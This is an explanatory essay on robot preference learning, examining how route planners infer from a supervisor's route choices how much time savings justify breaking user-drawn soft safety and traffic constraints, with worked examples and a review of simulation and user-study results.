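# Learning from users who sometimes accept safety-constraint violations for time savings

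## What it means to accept a safety violation to save time

A supervisor setting up a transport robot in a factory can mark an area on a map of the floor as closed to robots. Suppose the software then shows her two routes for the same delivery, one that avoids the closed area and takes 62 seconds and one that crosses it and takes 46, and she picks the faster one. *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, a 2018 paper by Wilde, Kulić and Stephen Smith at the University of Waterloo, introduces the problem with an example floor plan that has these two times.

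Preference learning is the part of robotics and machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they say and choose, so that a machine can act on it in cases they haven't been asked about. The supervisor's approval of the shortcut is evidence of what she wants, but it conflicts with the rule she drew earlier. The rule is a stated preference, which is what a person says or specifies that they want. Her approval is an observed choice, which is what a person picks when faced with concrete options. Because she let the robot break the rule to save 16 seconds, a program that plans tomorrow's deliveries has to determine how far the rule still applies.

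### Which rules a user can waive

A supervisor may not relax rules that the law or the machine's basic safety requires. A robot that stops for obstacles, for example, must do so however much of a hurry she is in. The factory-robot research keeps these rules fixed. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) tested the method on 31 people. They let users waive only constraints "that are not mandatory, e.g., for safety regulations", and told participants that the robot would avoid obstacles whatever traffic rules they drew. Wilde and Kulić set the same limit.

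A second kind of rule is one that a user adds for safety on top of the mandatory ones, such as a slow zone where many people walk. A third kind serves convenience or order, such as a one-way aisle that fits the existing flow of work. Users can waive both kinds in this research, and the software does not record which is which. It stores a user's rule as a set of places on the map plus an unknown number for how much the user cares about it. A closed area looks the same on the map whether she drew it to protect people on foot or to keep an aisle tidy, so her approval of the shortcut does not reveal which kind of rule she waived. The two kinds also overlap. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) observe in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* that road rules make robots more predictable to the people around them, which helps order and presumably safety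 too.

A "safety violation" here is therefore, at most, a breach of a rule that the user added for safety and had the authority to relax. No one in the factory-robot papers gives up a mandatory rule to save time.

A constraint is a rule that restricts what a system may do. Constraints are usually called hard if no gain may override them and soft if a large enough gain may. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a soft constraint from a standard language for planning problems, where it means a condition that the user would like a plan to meet but will go without if meeting it is too demanding or conflicts with other goals. For a robot that helps to cook, handing over the ingredients in the recipe is a hard constraint, and how often it opens the cupboards on the way is a soft one. The designers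 fix the hard constraints in advance, and the robot learns the soft ones. The hard constraints in this example are task goals rather than safety rules, so it illustrates only how the two kinds of constraint differ.

Narcomey and colleagues object to the common practice of combining both sorts into a single score, and the objection is strong for safety rules. If breaking a rule carries a finite penalty, a large enough time saving will always outweigh it. A hard constraint must be kept out of the score or carry an infinite penalty. In the factory-robot work, obstacles are part of the map on which the robot plans, while every rule the user draws gets a finite penalty. Mandatory rules are safe from the learning process only if somebody excludes them from what is to be learned, and the mathematics includes no check that anybody has done so.

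### From one choice to a number

The quantity to be learned is the weight of a constraint, meaning how much the user cares about it. Wilde and Kulić measure weights in seconds: the weight is the delay that the user would bear to avoid one violation. The cost of a route P is then

C(P) = t(P) + φ(P) · w

where t(P) is the travel time, w lists the weights, and φ(P) counts how many times the route violates each constraint. (Strictly, it counts the violating segments of the route; the example below treats the crossing as one violation.) The supervisor's detour costs 62. Her shortcut costs 46 + w, where w is the unknown weight of the closed area. If she always picks the cheaper route, approval means that 46 + w is no more than 62, and so w is at most 16 seconds. A refusal would have shown that w is at least 16. Had she then refused a different crossing that saved only 9 seconds, w would have to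 lie between 9 and 16.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith consider it unintuitive, and possibly too hard, for users to state how much time a violation must save to be acceptable. Probably few supervisors could say offhand whether avoiding a closed area is worth 12 seconds or 20. Choosing between two routes is easier, but the routes often differ in several respects at once. Narcomey and colleagues describe a user who prefers a robot that closes the cupboards and serves the snacks first over one that leaves the cupboards open and sets out the dishes first. She may care about the cupboards, the snacks or both, and her choice doesn't show which.

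The step from "she approved it" to "w is at most 16" also rests on a user model, the assumption that links a person's hidden preferences to their choices. Here the model is that she never errs. Wilde and Kulić concede that real users will at least occasionally contradict their own choices, and most of the field has adopted a more forgiving assumption, the noisily rational model, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the usual formula. The probability that a person takes action a is

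P(a) ∝ exp(θR(a))

where R(a) is the reward that the person expects from the action, and the probabilities of all available actions sum to one. The number θ, which other authors write as β, sets how reliable the person is. At θ = 0 she chooses at random, and as θ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

Let a route's reward be the negative of its cost, let θ be 0.2, and suppose that the closed area has a weight of 10 seconds. The detour then has a reward of −62 and the shortcut −56. The probability that the supervisor approves the shortcut depends only on the gap of 6, and is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2 × 6)), or about 77 percent. If the weight is 20 instead, the shortcut is worse by 4 seconds, so the supervisor would on balance rather keep her rule, but she still waives it with a probability of 31 percent.

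Bayesian updating uses this calculation to infer a user's weight from their choices. The program starts with a probability for each possible weight, multiplies it by the chance that a user with that weight would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If weights of 10 and 20 seconds start out equally likely, one approval raises the probability of 10 to about 71 percent, and a second approval of the same shortcut raises it to 86 percent.

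These figures depend heavily on θ, which somebody has to choose or estimate. A single approval raises the probability from 50 to 98 percent if θ is 1, but doesn't change it if θ is 0. The right θ also depends on the units, since a value suited to seconds is wrong for minutes. Wilde and colleagues avoid the problem of units by assuming only that the user answers in line with her weights more than half the time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work on training language models from human ratings, make a more basic objection in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which is that standard practice holds θ constant across people and questions even though human errors cluster in particular circumstances.

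Economists use the same formula but explain the noise differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which the person chooses without error, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. Kwon and colleagues attribute the noise to limits on the person's time and mental effort. The difference matters for the shortcut because a program that cannot see that the closed area is empty this afternoon cannot tell whether a supervisor approved the shortcut by mistake or because she knew the area was empty.

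Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference to whole courses of action. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The method is still used, for example in a project cited by Rawat and Rust that drew on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic and distance against factors such as hills, safety and scenery.

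### Five readings of an accepted violation

A low weight for the closed area is one explanation of what the supervisor did, but there are at least four others that are not equivalent to it.

1. She values the time more than the rule. She understood the trade when she drew the area and would have allowed this crossing from the start. The rule was soft all along, and a low weight describes it correctly.

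2. She has learned what the rule costs. Wilde and colleagues suspect that users often do not know how much their rules slow the robot down. On this reading the weight may be just as low, but the rule as she wrote it overstated her wishes, and so perhaps do the other rules she wrote that day. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a related case, a noisily rational chooser who starts with a wrong estimate of their own rewards and gradually corrects it. The average error shrinks as the choices accumulate, so later choices are generally the better evidence.

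3. She misjudges the risk. The interface in the factory-robot study lists travel times and broken rules, which gives her the saving to the second and leaves her to guess at the chance of an accident. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, according to the behavioural economics that Kwon and colleagues draw on, so her errors may lean in one direction instead of scattering. The noisily rational formula has no room for that. Between two options it always gives the better one a probability of at least one half.

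4. She is deferring to the system. The software proposed the shortcut, and she may take the proposal as advice from a machine that has done the sums. The support for this reading is thin. Horter and colleagues repeat a warning from the language-model literature that people who rate a system's output can be misled, which is a neighbouring problem and no evidence that factory supervisors defer to route planners.

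5. She made a slip. A person under time pressure may choose at random, and so may a person who can hardly tell two options apart, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes. Inattention has a similar effect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build it into their user model by giving each feature of a robot's movement its own attention value; where the value is zero, the person chooses as though the feature did not exist. If the supervisor compared the two times and overlooked the boundary, her approval carries no information about the boundary at all.

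More observation of the same kind may not separate these readings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how the person gets from wants to actions. They prove that any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person acts on them. Someone who wants speed and chooses well makes the same clicks as someone who wants the area kept clear and reliably picks the option she likes least. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because on their analysis these two explanations are about equally simple.

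Nobody would believe the perverse account of a real supervisor, and practical methods exclude it by assumption, as when they require that users answer correctly more than half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann do not object to such assumptions, but argue that they must come from something other than the behaviour. This matters even when the alternative accounts are quite ordinary. Repeating the question will expose many slips, since a random error often fails to recur, but a steady misjudgment recurs every time. If the supervisor underestimates the danger in the closed area today and again tomorrow, her second approval raises the program's estimate from 71 to 86 percent, just as it would if she had judged the danger correctly.

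## A factory robot that learns how much delay each rule is worth

In their 2018 paper, Wilde, Kulić and Smith assume that a supervisor comparing two routes always picks the one that better matches her true preferences. This assumption excludes slips, misjudged risks and deference to the robot, but it lets the researchers prove that the robot will eventually find the route she likes best.

### The factory floor as a graph

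The robot plans its routes on a graph, a network of points on the floor joined by short segments, each with a travel time. No segment runs through a wall or a machine, so the user's answers cannot send the robot into one. The graph for one real factory layout had 3,646 points and 12,456 segments.

Each of the user's rules covers some of these segments. A closed area covers the segments inside it, and a one-way road covers those that run against the permitted direction. For a speed limit, the graph has two segments between the same two points, one at normal speed and one at half speed, and the rule covers only the faster one. If two rules cover the same segment, their weights add up. The cost of a route is again C(P) = φ(P) · w + t(P), where φ(P) counts the route's violations segment by segment, w holds the hidden weights, and t(P) is the travel time. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying User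 Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, Wilde (2020) adds that a weight is also the smallest time saving for which the user would let the robot break the rule. If the program knew w, a standard shortest-path algorithm would find the user's best route at once.

Each answer narrows down w. When the user prefers route A to route B, A must cost her no more than B, and rearranging the two costs gives

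(φ(A) − φ(B)) · w ≤ t(B) − t(A)

The left side is A's extra violations, weighted by how much the user minds breaking each rule, and the right side is the time A saves. If A breaks one rule on one segment and B breaks none, the inequality reduces to the bounds already described. The time saved is an upper bound on the rule's weight if she accepts A and a lower bound if she keeps to B. When A and B break different rules, her answer limits only the difference between the two weights, so she could care a great deal about both rules or hardly at all about either.

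### Two answers about two closed areas

Wilde, Kulić and Smith illustrate the method on a tiny map with two closed areas, each covering a single segment. Every segment takes 1 unit of time, and going round either area adds 2 units to the trip. The robot can choose from four routes.

| Route | Time | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Around both areas | 8 | 8 |
| Through area 1, around area 2 | 6 | 6 + w1 |
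| Through area 2, around area 1 | 6 | 6 + w2 |
| Through both areas | 4 | 4 + w1 + w2 |

The program starts with weights high enough that breaking a rule is never worthwhile. It sets both to 8, the duration of the rule-abiding route, so the penalty for any route that breaks a rule totals more than 8 once its travel time is added. For its first alternative, it tries weights of zero, which make the fastest route the best one, so it offers the user the route through both areas.

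She accepts, so 4 + w1 + w2 is at most 8 and the two weights sum to at most 4. Her approval does not show how she would divide that total between the areas.

Next she compares the route through both areas with the one that crosses area 1 but goes around area 2. She prefers the second route, although it takes 2 units longer. So 6 + w1 is at most 4 + w1 + w2, which means w2 is at least 2. Her two answers also imply that w1 is at most 2, although nobody asked her about area 1 on its own.

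The cost of the route around area 2 is 6 + w1, which is at most 8, so this route is at least as good as the one that avoids both areas. The cost of the route that crosses only area 2 is at least 8, so the program can discard it without showing it to her.

The feasible space is the set of all weights consistent with the answers so far. With two rules, it is a region on a graph with w1 on one axis and w2 on the other. It starts as a square with sides of 8. Her first answer cuts off everything beyond a diagonal line and leaves a triangle in the corner. Her second removes the part of that triangle where w2 is below 2. This leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2), which has one thirty-second of the original area. Each additional rule adds a dimension, but every answer still makes a flat cut.

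Inside the small triangle, w2 could be anything from 2 to 4 and w1 anything from 0 to 2. The program doesn't need to narrow them down further, because the same route is best throughout the triangle. Wilde, Kulić and Smith call a set of weights that share a best route an equivalence region. This map has four such regions, one for each route, and they meet at the point (2, 2), where every route costs 8. A user who would wait 3 units to keep the robot out of area 2 and another who would wait 7 get the same route, provided that both value area 1 at less than 2. But they would want different routes on a delivery where going around area 2 took 5 units longer, so answers that are precise enough to choose a route for one delivery may be too vague for another.

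### Choosing which routes to show

With twenty rules nobody can draw the feasible space, and the program has to search it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks weights that fit all the answers so far and lead to a route it has not yet tried.
2. It computes the best route for those weights.
3. The user sees this route beside her current favourite, with the rules that each one breaks and the difference in time.
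4. The route she chooses becomes the favourite, and her answer makes another cut in the feasible space.
5. The rounds end when the program finds no new route or reaches a fixed number of questions.

The robot keeps driving the current favourite route during this process, and the user answers the next question when it suits her. For a single delivery, then, the robot never takes a rule-breaking route that she has not picked on a screen.

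Picking the weights is the hard part, and Wilde, Kulić and Smith try two methods. The first, vertex search, moves along the corners of the feasible space. It starts at the weights of the currently preferred route, then moves from corner to neighbouring corner, computing the route at each, until it finds a new route. Each step takes little computation, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers. Many corners also differ only in the weights of rules that don't affect the delivery, such as one for a closed area at the far end of the building.

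Minimal search starts from the lowest weights that the user's answers allow, which amounts to assuming that she cares as little about her rules as those answers permit. Wilde describes the result as showing her the fastest route her answers haven't ruled out. If she has already seen that route, the program takes each rule the route breaks and looks for weights that are high for that rule and low for the rest. If this produces no new route, it falls back on vertex search.

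Before the user has answered any questions, the lowest weights are zero, so the first alternative is the fastest route on the map, whatever rules it breaks. The order of the questions does not affect the final cost for a user who never errs. But a real supervisor who has just seen a route through five of her zones might find a route through two of them moderate by comparison. Wilde, Kulić and Smith do not examine such effects, though they list a search that takes the user into account as future work.

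### Why the questions run out

The proof that the method works relies on using each rejected route to rule out weights. A user would not reject a route that her weights made the best of all, so the program can discard that route's entire equivalence region. If she likes two routes equally, her weights must lie where the routes' costs are equal, and the feasible space loses a dimension, as when a triangle shrinks to a line. The process must end because a finite map has finitely many routes and the user has written finitely many rules. The guarantee requires a search that always finds a new route if there is one.

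The program can tell whether to stop by checking only the corners of the feasible space. The feasible space and the equivalence regions are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in one of them stays inside it, so if every corner leads to the same route, every point in between does too. In the two-rule example, the route around area 2 has a cost of 6 at the corner (0, 2), where it ties with the route through both areas. At (0, 4) its cost is also 6, which is 2 units below the next best route, and at (2, 2) it ties with all the others. No other route therefore has a lower cost anywhere in the triangle.

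Though finite, the number of questions can be impractically large. In the worst case, the user would have to judge every route between the start and the destination, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map. The stopping test has a similar problem because the number of corners grows too. Wilde, Kulić and Smith suspected in 2018 that computing equivalence regions was intractable in general, and Wilde later proved it in his thesis. Describing even one region is as hard as counting all the routes between two points, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. In their simulations, the three researchers therefore stop each vertex search after 50 steps. The program they ran differs slightly from the one in the proof and could in principle stop before it finds the best route.

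### Simulated users on real factory layouts

Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested the method with simulated users on the layouts of real industrial facilities. Each user had hidden weights and answered up to 30 questions exactly according to the cost formula. The baseline was the route an ordinary planner would choose if it treated every rule as binding. The researchers scored each route by its cost under the user's own weights, which includes travel time and a charge for every violation.

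The first experiment had three types of user. The "low-trust" user wrote 20 rules and cared relatively little about each. The "moderate" user wrote 10 rules with moderate or high weights, and the "high-trust" user wrote only 4, all with high weights. The program settled on a route for each user after five to eight rounds. The low-trust user gained the most, because her best route outperformed the rule-abiding one by over 80 percent. The high-trust user seldom accepted a violation, because the rule-abiding route was usually her best.

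This pattern arises partly because the authors designed the characters so that a person who distrusts the robot writes many rules but would give up most of them to save a little time. Such a person could just as well write 20 rules and want all of them followed, in which case asking her about shortcuts would help her little.

In the second experiment, Wilde, Kulić and Smith drew the weights at random between zero and a set fraction of the rule-abiding trip's duration. The table shows how many rounds minimal search needed and the improvement in cost over the rule-abiding route.

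| Number of rules | Weights up to 0.5% of the trip | Weights up to 5% | Weights up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 rounds, 24.9% | 9 rounds, 22.3% | 4 rounds, 8.1% |
| 10 | 6 rounds, 27.6% | 9 rounds, 26.1% | 12 rounds, 9.7% |
| 20 | 11 rounds, 38.1% | 11 rounds, 33.5% | 11 rounds, 15.4% |

Even the lowest weights can add up, because the formula applies them to every segment. On a 62-second trip, a weight of 0.5 percent is about 0.3 seconds per segment, so crossing a closed area 30 segments wide would add a penalty of up to 9 seconds.

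Increasing the number of rules from 5 to 20 less than doubled the average number of rounds. The questions led to a final route better than the rule-abiding one in 57.4 percent of the trials. Minimal search found good routes earlier than vertex search. After two rounds, it had the better route in 27 percent of the trials, compared with 10 percent for vertex search, and by the ninth round the two always tied.

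Minimal search needed the fewest rounds when users cared very little or a great deal about the rules. With the lowest weights, it came within 10 percent of the best cost after one or two rounds, presumably because it starts by guessing that users do not care. With the highest weights, it needed only one round, since the rule-abiding route was often the best from the start. With weights in between, users had to answer for eight or nine rounds, nearly the whole session, to get a route that good. All users also had a long wait in each round, because finding new weights took 22.5 to 54 seconds on average.

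The simulated users choose by the same formula that the program assumes, so these results measure the speed of the search but cannot show whether real people choose this way. Wilde, Kulić and Smith concede that their invented data may not reflect real users, and Wilde and colleagues later tested the method in a user study.

### Letting users set the trade-off themselves

A program could also ask users for the trade-off directly instead of inferring it. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, built a screen on which users mix goals by blending colours. Their robot crosses an urban map with enemies on it, and the user can tell it to go quickly (red), stealthily (green) or safely (blue), where "safely" means keeping a distance from obstacles. The program first computes a set of routes that are Pareto optimal, which means roughly that no other route is better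 on every goal. If the user then blends equal amounts of red and blue, the program highlights the route in that set whose scores come closest to half quick and half safe.

Shaikh and Goodrich compared the palette with three other designs: sliders that always add up to 100, a triangle of blended colours called the prism, and a map on which users draw a route themselves. Twenty-four people, all but one university students, tried all four. They matched the requested trade-off with at least 90 percent accuracy when using the palette, the sliders and the prism. Drawing a route was slower and less accurate. The prism took longer than the palette or the sliders, apparently because people could not tell where to click. Participants ranked the palette easiest to use.

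Setting a mix looks far more direct than answering a dozen questions about pairs of routes, but the participants set it to match orders they were given. They read, for example, that the commander needed a quick and safe path, and the study measured how well they turned those words into a setting. Nobody asked how much safety they would themselves give up for speed, which the Waterloo researchers expect users to find hard to say. The palette also had three goals to balance, while the low-trust user in the factory simulations had 20 rules. The prism cannot handle more than three goals, and Shaikh and Goodrich think more colours might make the palette less intuitive.

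A percentage on the palette has no fixed value in seconds, because the program rescales each goal so that the worst available route scores 0 and the best scores 1. The same mix of percentages can therefore trade distance for clearance at a different rate on each map, whereas a weight of 16 seconds means the same thing from one delivery to the next.

The palette lets the user judge routes as well as state preferences, because the map highlights the matching route as she mixes and she can keep adjusting until she likes what she sees. Neither team tested its approach against the other's, so the case for learning from choices depends on the plausible but untested idea that people judge a route more reliably than they set a number.

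### What the cost formula leaves out

Adding up the weights assumes that a violation is just as bad whatever else the robot is doing. Suppose the supervisor would let the robot speed through a slow zone to save 3 seconds, and would let it drive the wrong way down an aisle to save another 3. According to the formula, she would accept both at once to save 6 seconds, but she may well consider speeding the wrong way down an aisle much worse than the two violations added together. The total penalty can also be too high. If she draws two overlapping rules to protect the same people, the formula counts the same danger twice when the robot breaks both.

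Counting violations by segment causes a different problem. Wilde, Kulić and Smith define a weight as the time saving for which the user would accept a violation, but their formula adds the weight for every segment on which the route breaks the rule. The definition and the formula agree only if a crossing covers one segment, as in their small example. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot cross ten segments of a closed area to save 16 seconds. The program infers that the weight is at most 1.6 seconds per segment. On another delivery, the robot could save 5 seconds by crossing two segments of the same area. The program predicts that she will agree, because the weights for two segments total at most 3.2 seconds. But if she objects to the robot entering the area at all, and would allow it only to save at least 15 seconds, however far the robot goes, she would refuse. The weights also depend on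 how finely the engineers divide the floor, because halving the length of the segments doubles the number of violations counted for the same crossing.

In the 2018 design, such an error does limited damage because the user approves each route before the robot drives it. The error matters more when a program uses the same weights for several deliveries. The version that Wilde and colleagues tried on real users combines answers across trips, so an answer about one trip can change the route of another without the user comparing the two. That version also rewards the robot for using roads the user has drawn, so she may accept a violation on a route that takes longer. In the 2018 design, every weight is zero or more, so a route that breaks a rule must be faster to beat the rule-abiding one.

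The formula includes neither the probability of an accident nor its severity. A supervisor who closes an area because people walk there presumably considers both, but her weight merges them into a single number. If she thinks a collision has probability p and would be as bad as a delay of H seconds, her approval of a shortcut that saves 16 seconds shows only that p × H is at most 16. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm worth 16,000 seconds fits her answer as well as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm worth 16 million. If twice as many people start to use the area, p may double, and her weight should double with it, but the program would keep using the old weight. The formula also has no separate weight for the people on foot, who would suffer the harm. Route planners can work with probabilities. For example, Shaikh and Goodrich's stealth score uses distance and visibility to estimate the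 chance that an enemy will see the robot.

Assuming that the user never errs also makes the method brittle, because each answer permanently rules out some weights. If the user in the two-rule example clicks on the wrong route in the second question, the program concludes that w2 is at most 2, drops the route she wants and never offers it again. A later probabilistic version by Wilde and colleagues treats the 2018 model as the special case of a user who is always right. A change of mind has the same effect as a mistaken click. Narcomey and colleagues, whose kitchen robot also learns from choices between two behaviours, explicitly assume that preferences stay constant and that the questions do not influence them.

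Wilde, Kulić and Smith restrict the method to "less important constraints that are not mandatory for safety reasons". A simple way to enforce this restriction is to delete from the graph the segments that a mandatory rule forbids, so that no path can use them. A rule that someone draws on the user's screen has no such protection, and the program's first question may give her the option of waiving it.

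Wilde writes in his thesis that the robot learns which constraints are hard and which are soft. But a user's choices can show only that she refused every time saving available on the current map. She might refuse to let the robot cross a closed area to save one minute, but allow it to save ten if a new wall lengthens the detour. A hard constraint has to hold however long the detour becomes, and no number of refusals can show that a constraint is hard.

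## Thirty-one people revise their own traffic rules

In the 2018 experiments, the researchers assigned weights to the simulated users. Wilde and colleagues wanted to know whether real people would let a robot break rules they had drawn on a map. Their 31 participants came mostly from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-four belonged to its engineering faculty, and 22 had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Ten had used the system once before, for instance in the pilot, and the other 21 had never seen it.

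### Drawing the rules

Each session took about an hour. Participants watched a video, practised on a small map and then received the floor plan of a simulated factory, adapted from a real one. The factory had loading docks, storage, an assembly line, a charging area, a zone where many people walk, and rooms where staff work and take breaks. The robot had to be able to reach every area except the break rooms and was never allowed to cross the assembly line.

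Participants could draw any number of areas to avoid, zones where the robot must slow down, and one-way or two-way roads. The instructions explained that the robot could find its way and avoid obstacles without any of these rules, which were only "meant to guide the robot's behavior", so accepting a rule violation never meant giving up obstacle avoidance.

Participants drew an average of 21 rules each, ranging from 10 to 38. Roads were the most common kind and, unlike the others, they attract the robot as well as restrict it. A one-way road carries a penalty for each segment the robot drives in the wrong direction and a reward for each segment it drives in the right one. The reward is a negative weight in the cost formula. The reward must be slightly smaller than the travel time of the road's shortest segment, or the robot could lower its cost by driving in circles. A two-way road counts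 as two one-way roads side by side, so the program has four constraints to learn about.

### Up to twenty choices

Participants then compared pairs of routes up to 20 times. The map showed both routes for a delivery, and a menu gave their travel times and listed the rules each one broke. When a participant selected a route, the map highlighted it and outlined the rules it broke. The list covered only penalties. Leaving a road for open floor broke no rule, so the list did not include the road.

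As in the 2018 design, one of the two routes was always the participant's current favourite. At the start, this was the route that broke none of her rules and used her roads as much as possible.

To choose which delivery to show her, the program drew five at random in each round and computed a new alternative for each, starting from the lowest weights that fitted her answers so far. It then showed her the delivery whose alternative saved the most time. The early questions therefore tended to compare very different routes, with large time savings, and the later pairs looked more alike.

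The program used every answer for all the deliveries. Suppose a participant lets the robot cross a closed area on its way to the loading dock, which saves 16 seconds and counts as one violation. The weight of the area is then at most 16. If crossing the same area on the way to storage would save 20 seconds, the program can infer without asking that she would allow that too. Wilde and colleagues call this passive learning. It lets the program learn more from 20 answers, but the robot may take routes its user has never judged.

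Some of those routes can be slower than the ones they replace. Wilde and colleagues describe a choice between a direct route and a longer one that cuts through an area to avoid but then follows a road. If the user's other answers have shown that she cares little about avoiding the area and a good deal about following the road, the program will rank the longer route higher and pick it without asking her to compare the two.

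### Keeping the highest weights that fit

After 20 answers, a range of weights could still fit, and the program needed one set to plan with. Wilde and colleagues used the weights with the highest sum among those consistent with the participant's answers, an approach they call conservative. The program therefore plans as if the participant cared about the rules as much as the answers permit, although it chooses its questions on the opposite assumption. In the example above, the closed area gets a weight of 16, so the robot may cross it to save 20 seconds but not to save 12, even though the participant might have allowed that as well.

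This default is sensible for rules that may protect people, but it protects the rules only as a group. Suppose her one answer was to accept a route through two closed areas that saved 16 seconds. The two weights then add up to at most 16, and any split that totals 16 gives the highest sum, whether it is 8 and 8 or 16 and 0. Common solvers for this kind of problem stop at a corner of the feasible space, which here means giving all 16 to one area and none to the other. The robot would then cross the area with zero weight to save a single second.

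The reward for using a road is a negative weight, so the highest value it can take is zero. Taken literally, the formula's last step therefore removes the robot's preference for a road unless the participant's answers have ruled that out, which is the opposite of cautious. Wilde and colleagues may have intended something else, since they describe their program as relaxing constraints only after feedback. If the program did follow the formula as printed, part of the time it saved came from this step rather than from anyone's choice.

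### What the participants accepted

Thirty of the 31 participants chose an alternative over their current favourite at least once, and on average they did so in 44 percent of their choices. They turned down the initial, rule-abiding route at some point for 62 percent of the deliveries they saw.

The 44 percent doesn't measure how often people waived their rules, because some of the alternatives only made less use of roads. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many did, or break the figure down by kind of rule, so readers can't tell how often anyone let the robot speed through a slow zone or enter an area to avoid. Some accepted alternatives may have restored a rule. In the two-area example from the 2018 paper, the user's second answer favours a new route because it goes around an area that her current favourite crosses, and the counting method used here would include that as an accepted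 alternative. The 62 percent avoids this last problem because it counts only deliveries on which the participant rejected the initial route, but it still combines broken rules with reduced use of roads.

Both percentages would presumably have been different, even with the same participants, if the program had picked the pairs in some other way. It looked for large time savings, which are tempting, but it started from low weights, which tend to produce routes that break many rules at once and are easier to refuse.

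Wilde and colleagues compared the average duration of the robot's deliveries with what it would have been on a floor without rules. Deliveries took 1.81 times as long under the rules as first drawn and 1.55 times as long under the revised weights, so the revision shortened them by about 14 percent. A route planner calculated these times for every delivery in the scenario, including any that a given participant never saw.

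The rules originally added 81 percent to the travel time and still added 55 percent afterwards, so about two thirds of the delay remained. Some drop was almost certain once anyone accepted a violation because, roads aside, a route that breaks a rule can only beat the rule-abiding one by being faster. Part of the remaining delay may be due to the cap of 20 questions and the cautious last step. Even so, the participants did not abandon their rules wholesale once they saw how much time they could save.

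The sets of rules also became more alike in their effect. The standard deviation of the time ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and the participants with the highest initial ratios improved the most. Wilde and colleagues support the second finding with a correlation of −0.88 between a participant's initial ratio and the change in it. This correlation adds almost nothing to the first finding, because a drop in standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.22, whatever its cause, guarantees a correlation no weaker than about −0.86.

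### What the time savings cost

The robot became less predictable as it became faster. Wilde and colleagues measured this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that here measures how uncertain the robot's next move is at each point on the floor. Points with several equally good ways to go add the most to the score, and points with only one way out add nothing. The average rose from 0.881 to 0.914 of the score for a floor without rules, so by this measure the rules removed about 12 percent of the robot's freedom before the revision and about 9 percent after it. Some increase was inevitable because the program starts with every rule at full strength and can only relax them.

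Predictability was a large part of the reason for having rules. Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018), in *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, explain that people working near a robot find it hard to anticipate when it takes the fastest path, and they cite earlier research that links predictable behaviour to trust. Yet the screen in the later study gave no figure for predictability. It showed the time saved in seconds, but showed the loss only as a list of broken rules, whose importance the participant had to remember. The people who would have had to guess the robot's next move were imaginary. If she had drawn a road to help them predict its path, the list did not show when an alternative merely left that road.

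### Did people know what their rules cost?

Wilde and colleagues conclude that users are unaware of the impact of their rules, and so let the robot break those rules once they see the alternatives. On this account, the participants learned from the comparisons, and their choices are a better guide to what they want than the rules they wrote.

The best evidence for this comes from the 2018 study by Blidaru and colleagues, in which eight students drew no-go zones and roads for a simulated warehouse robot. The software enforced the rules strictly by deleting the forbidden segments from the map. One student's rules left the robot no route from one of its starting points to one of its destinations, and the student never noticed. Excluding that case, the rules lengthened the robot's trips by about 17 percent on average. The students then rated how well they had specified the task. The three whose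 rules lengthened trips the least gave themselves an average of 7.3 out of 10, while those whose rules lengthened trips more averaged 8.8.

The unnoticed blockage is hard to explain except by ignorance, but it involved only one person. The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants were asked how well they had specified the robot's task, with no mention of speed, and someone who cared about an orderly warehouse could reasonably rate strict rules highly. Blidaru and colleagues want to see the results confirmed with more people. *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks* (Blidaru, 2019), a master's thesis that covers both studies, nevertheless draws the same conclusion from the two together, that inexperienced users have difficulty writing efficient rules and judging how well they have done.

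The larger study also offers some support. After the comparisons, participants whose rules had produced more constraints rated their own work lower, with a correlation of −0.65. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons had shown participants the drawbacks of their rules. But they report the correlation only for this one rating, so it is unclear whether the same people had been just as critical beforehand. The average rating also stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session. One would expect a larger change from people who had just learned that their rules nearly doubled the robot's travel time.

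People with more rules also accepted alternatives on more of their deliveries. The correlation was 0.51 for the number of rules drawn and 0.60 for the number of constraints these produced. One possible explanation is that people didn't foresee the combined effect of their rules, which must be harder with 38 rules than with 10. Another is that more rules usually mean longer detours, so a shortcut saves more time. Someone who valued each rule at 10 seconds, and knew how much time they all added, would still accept more shortcuts after drawing 38 rules than after drawing 10.

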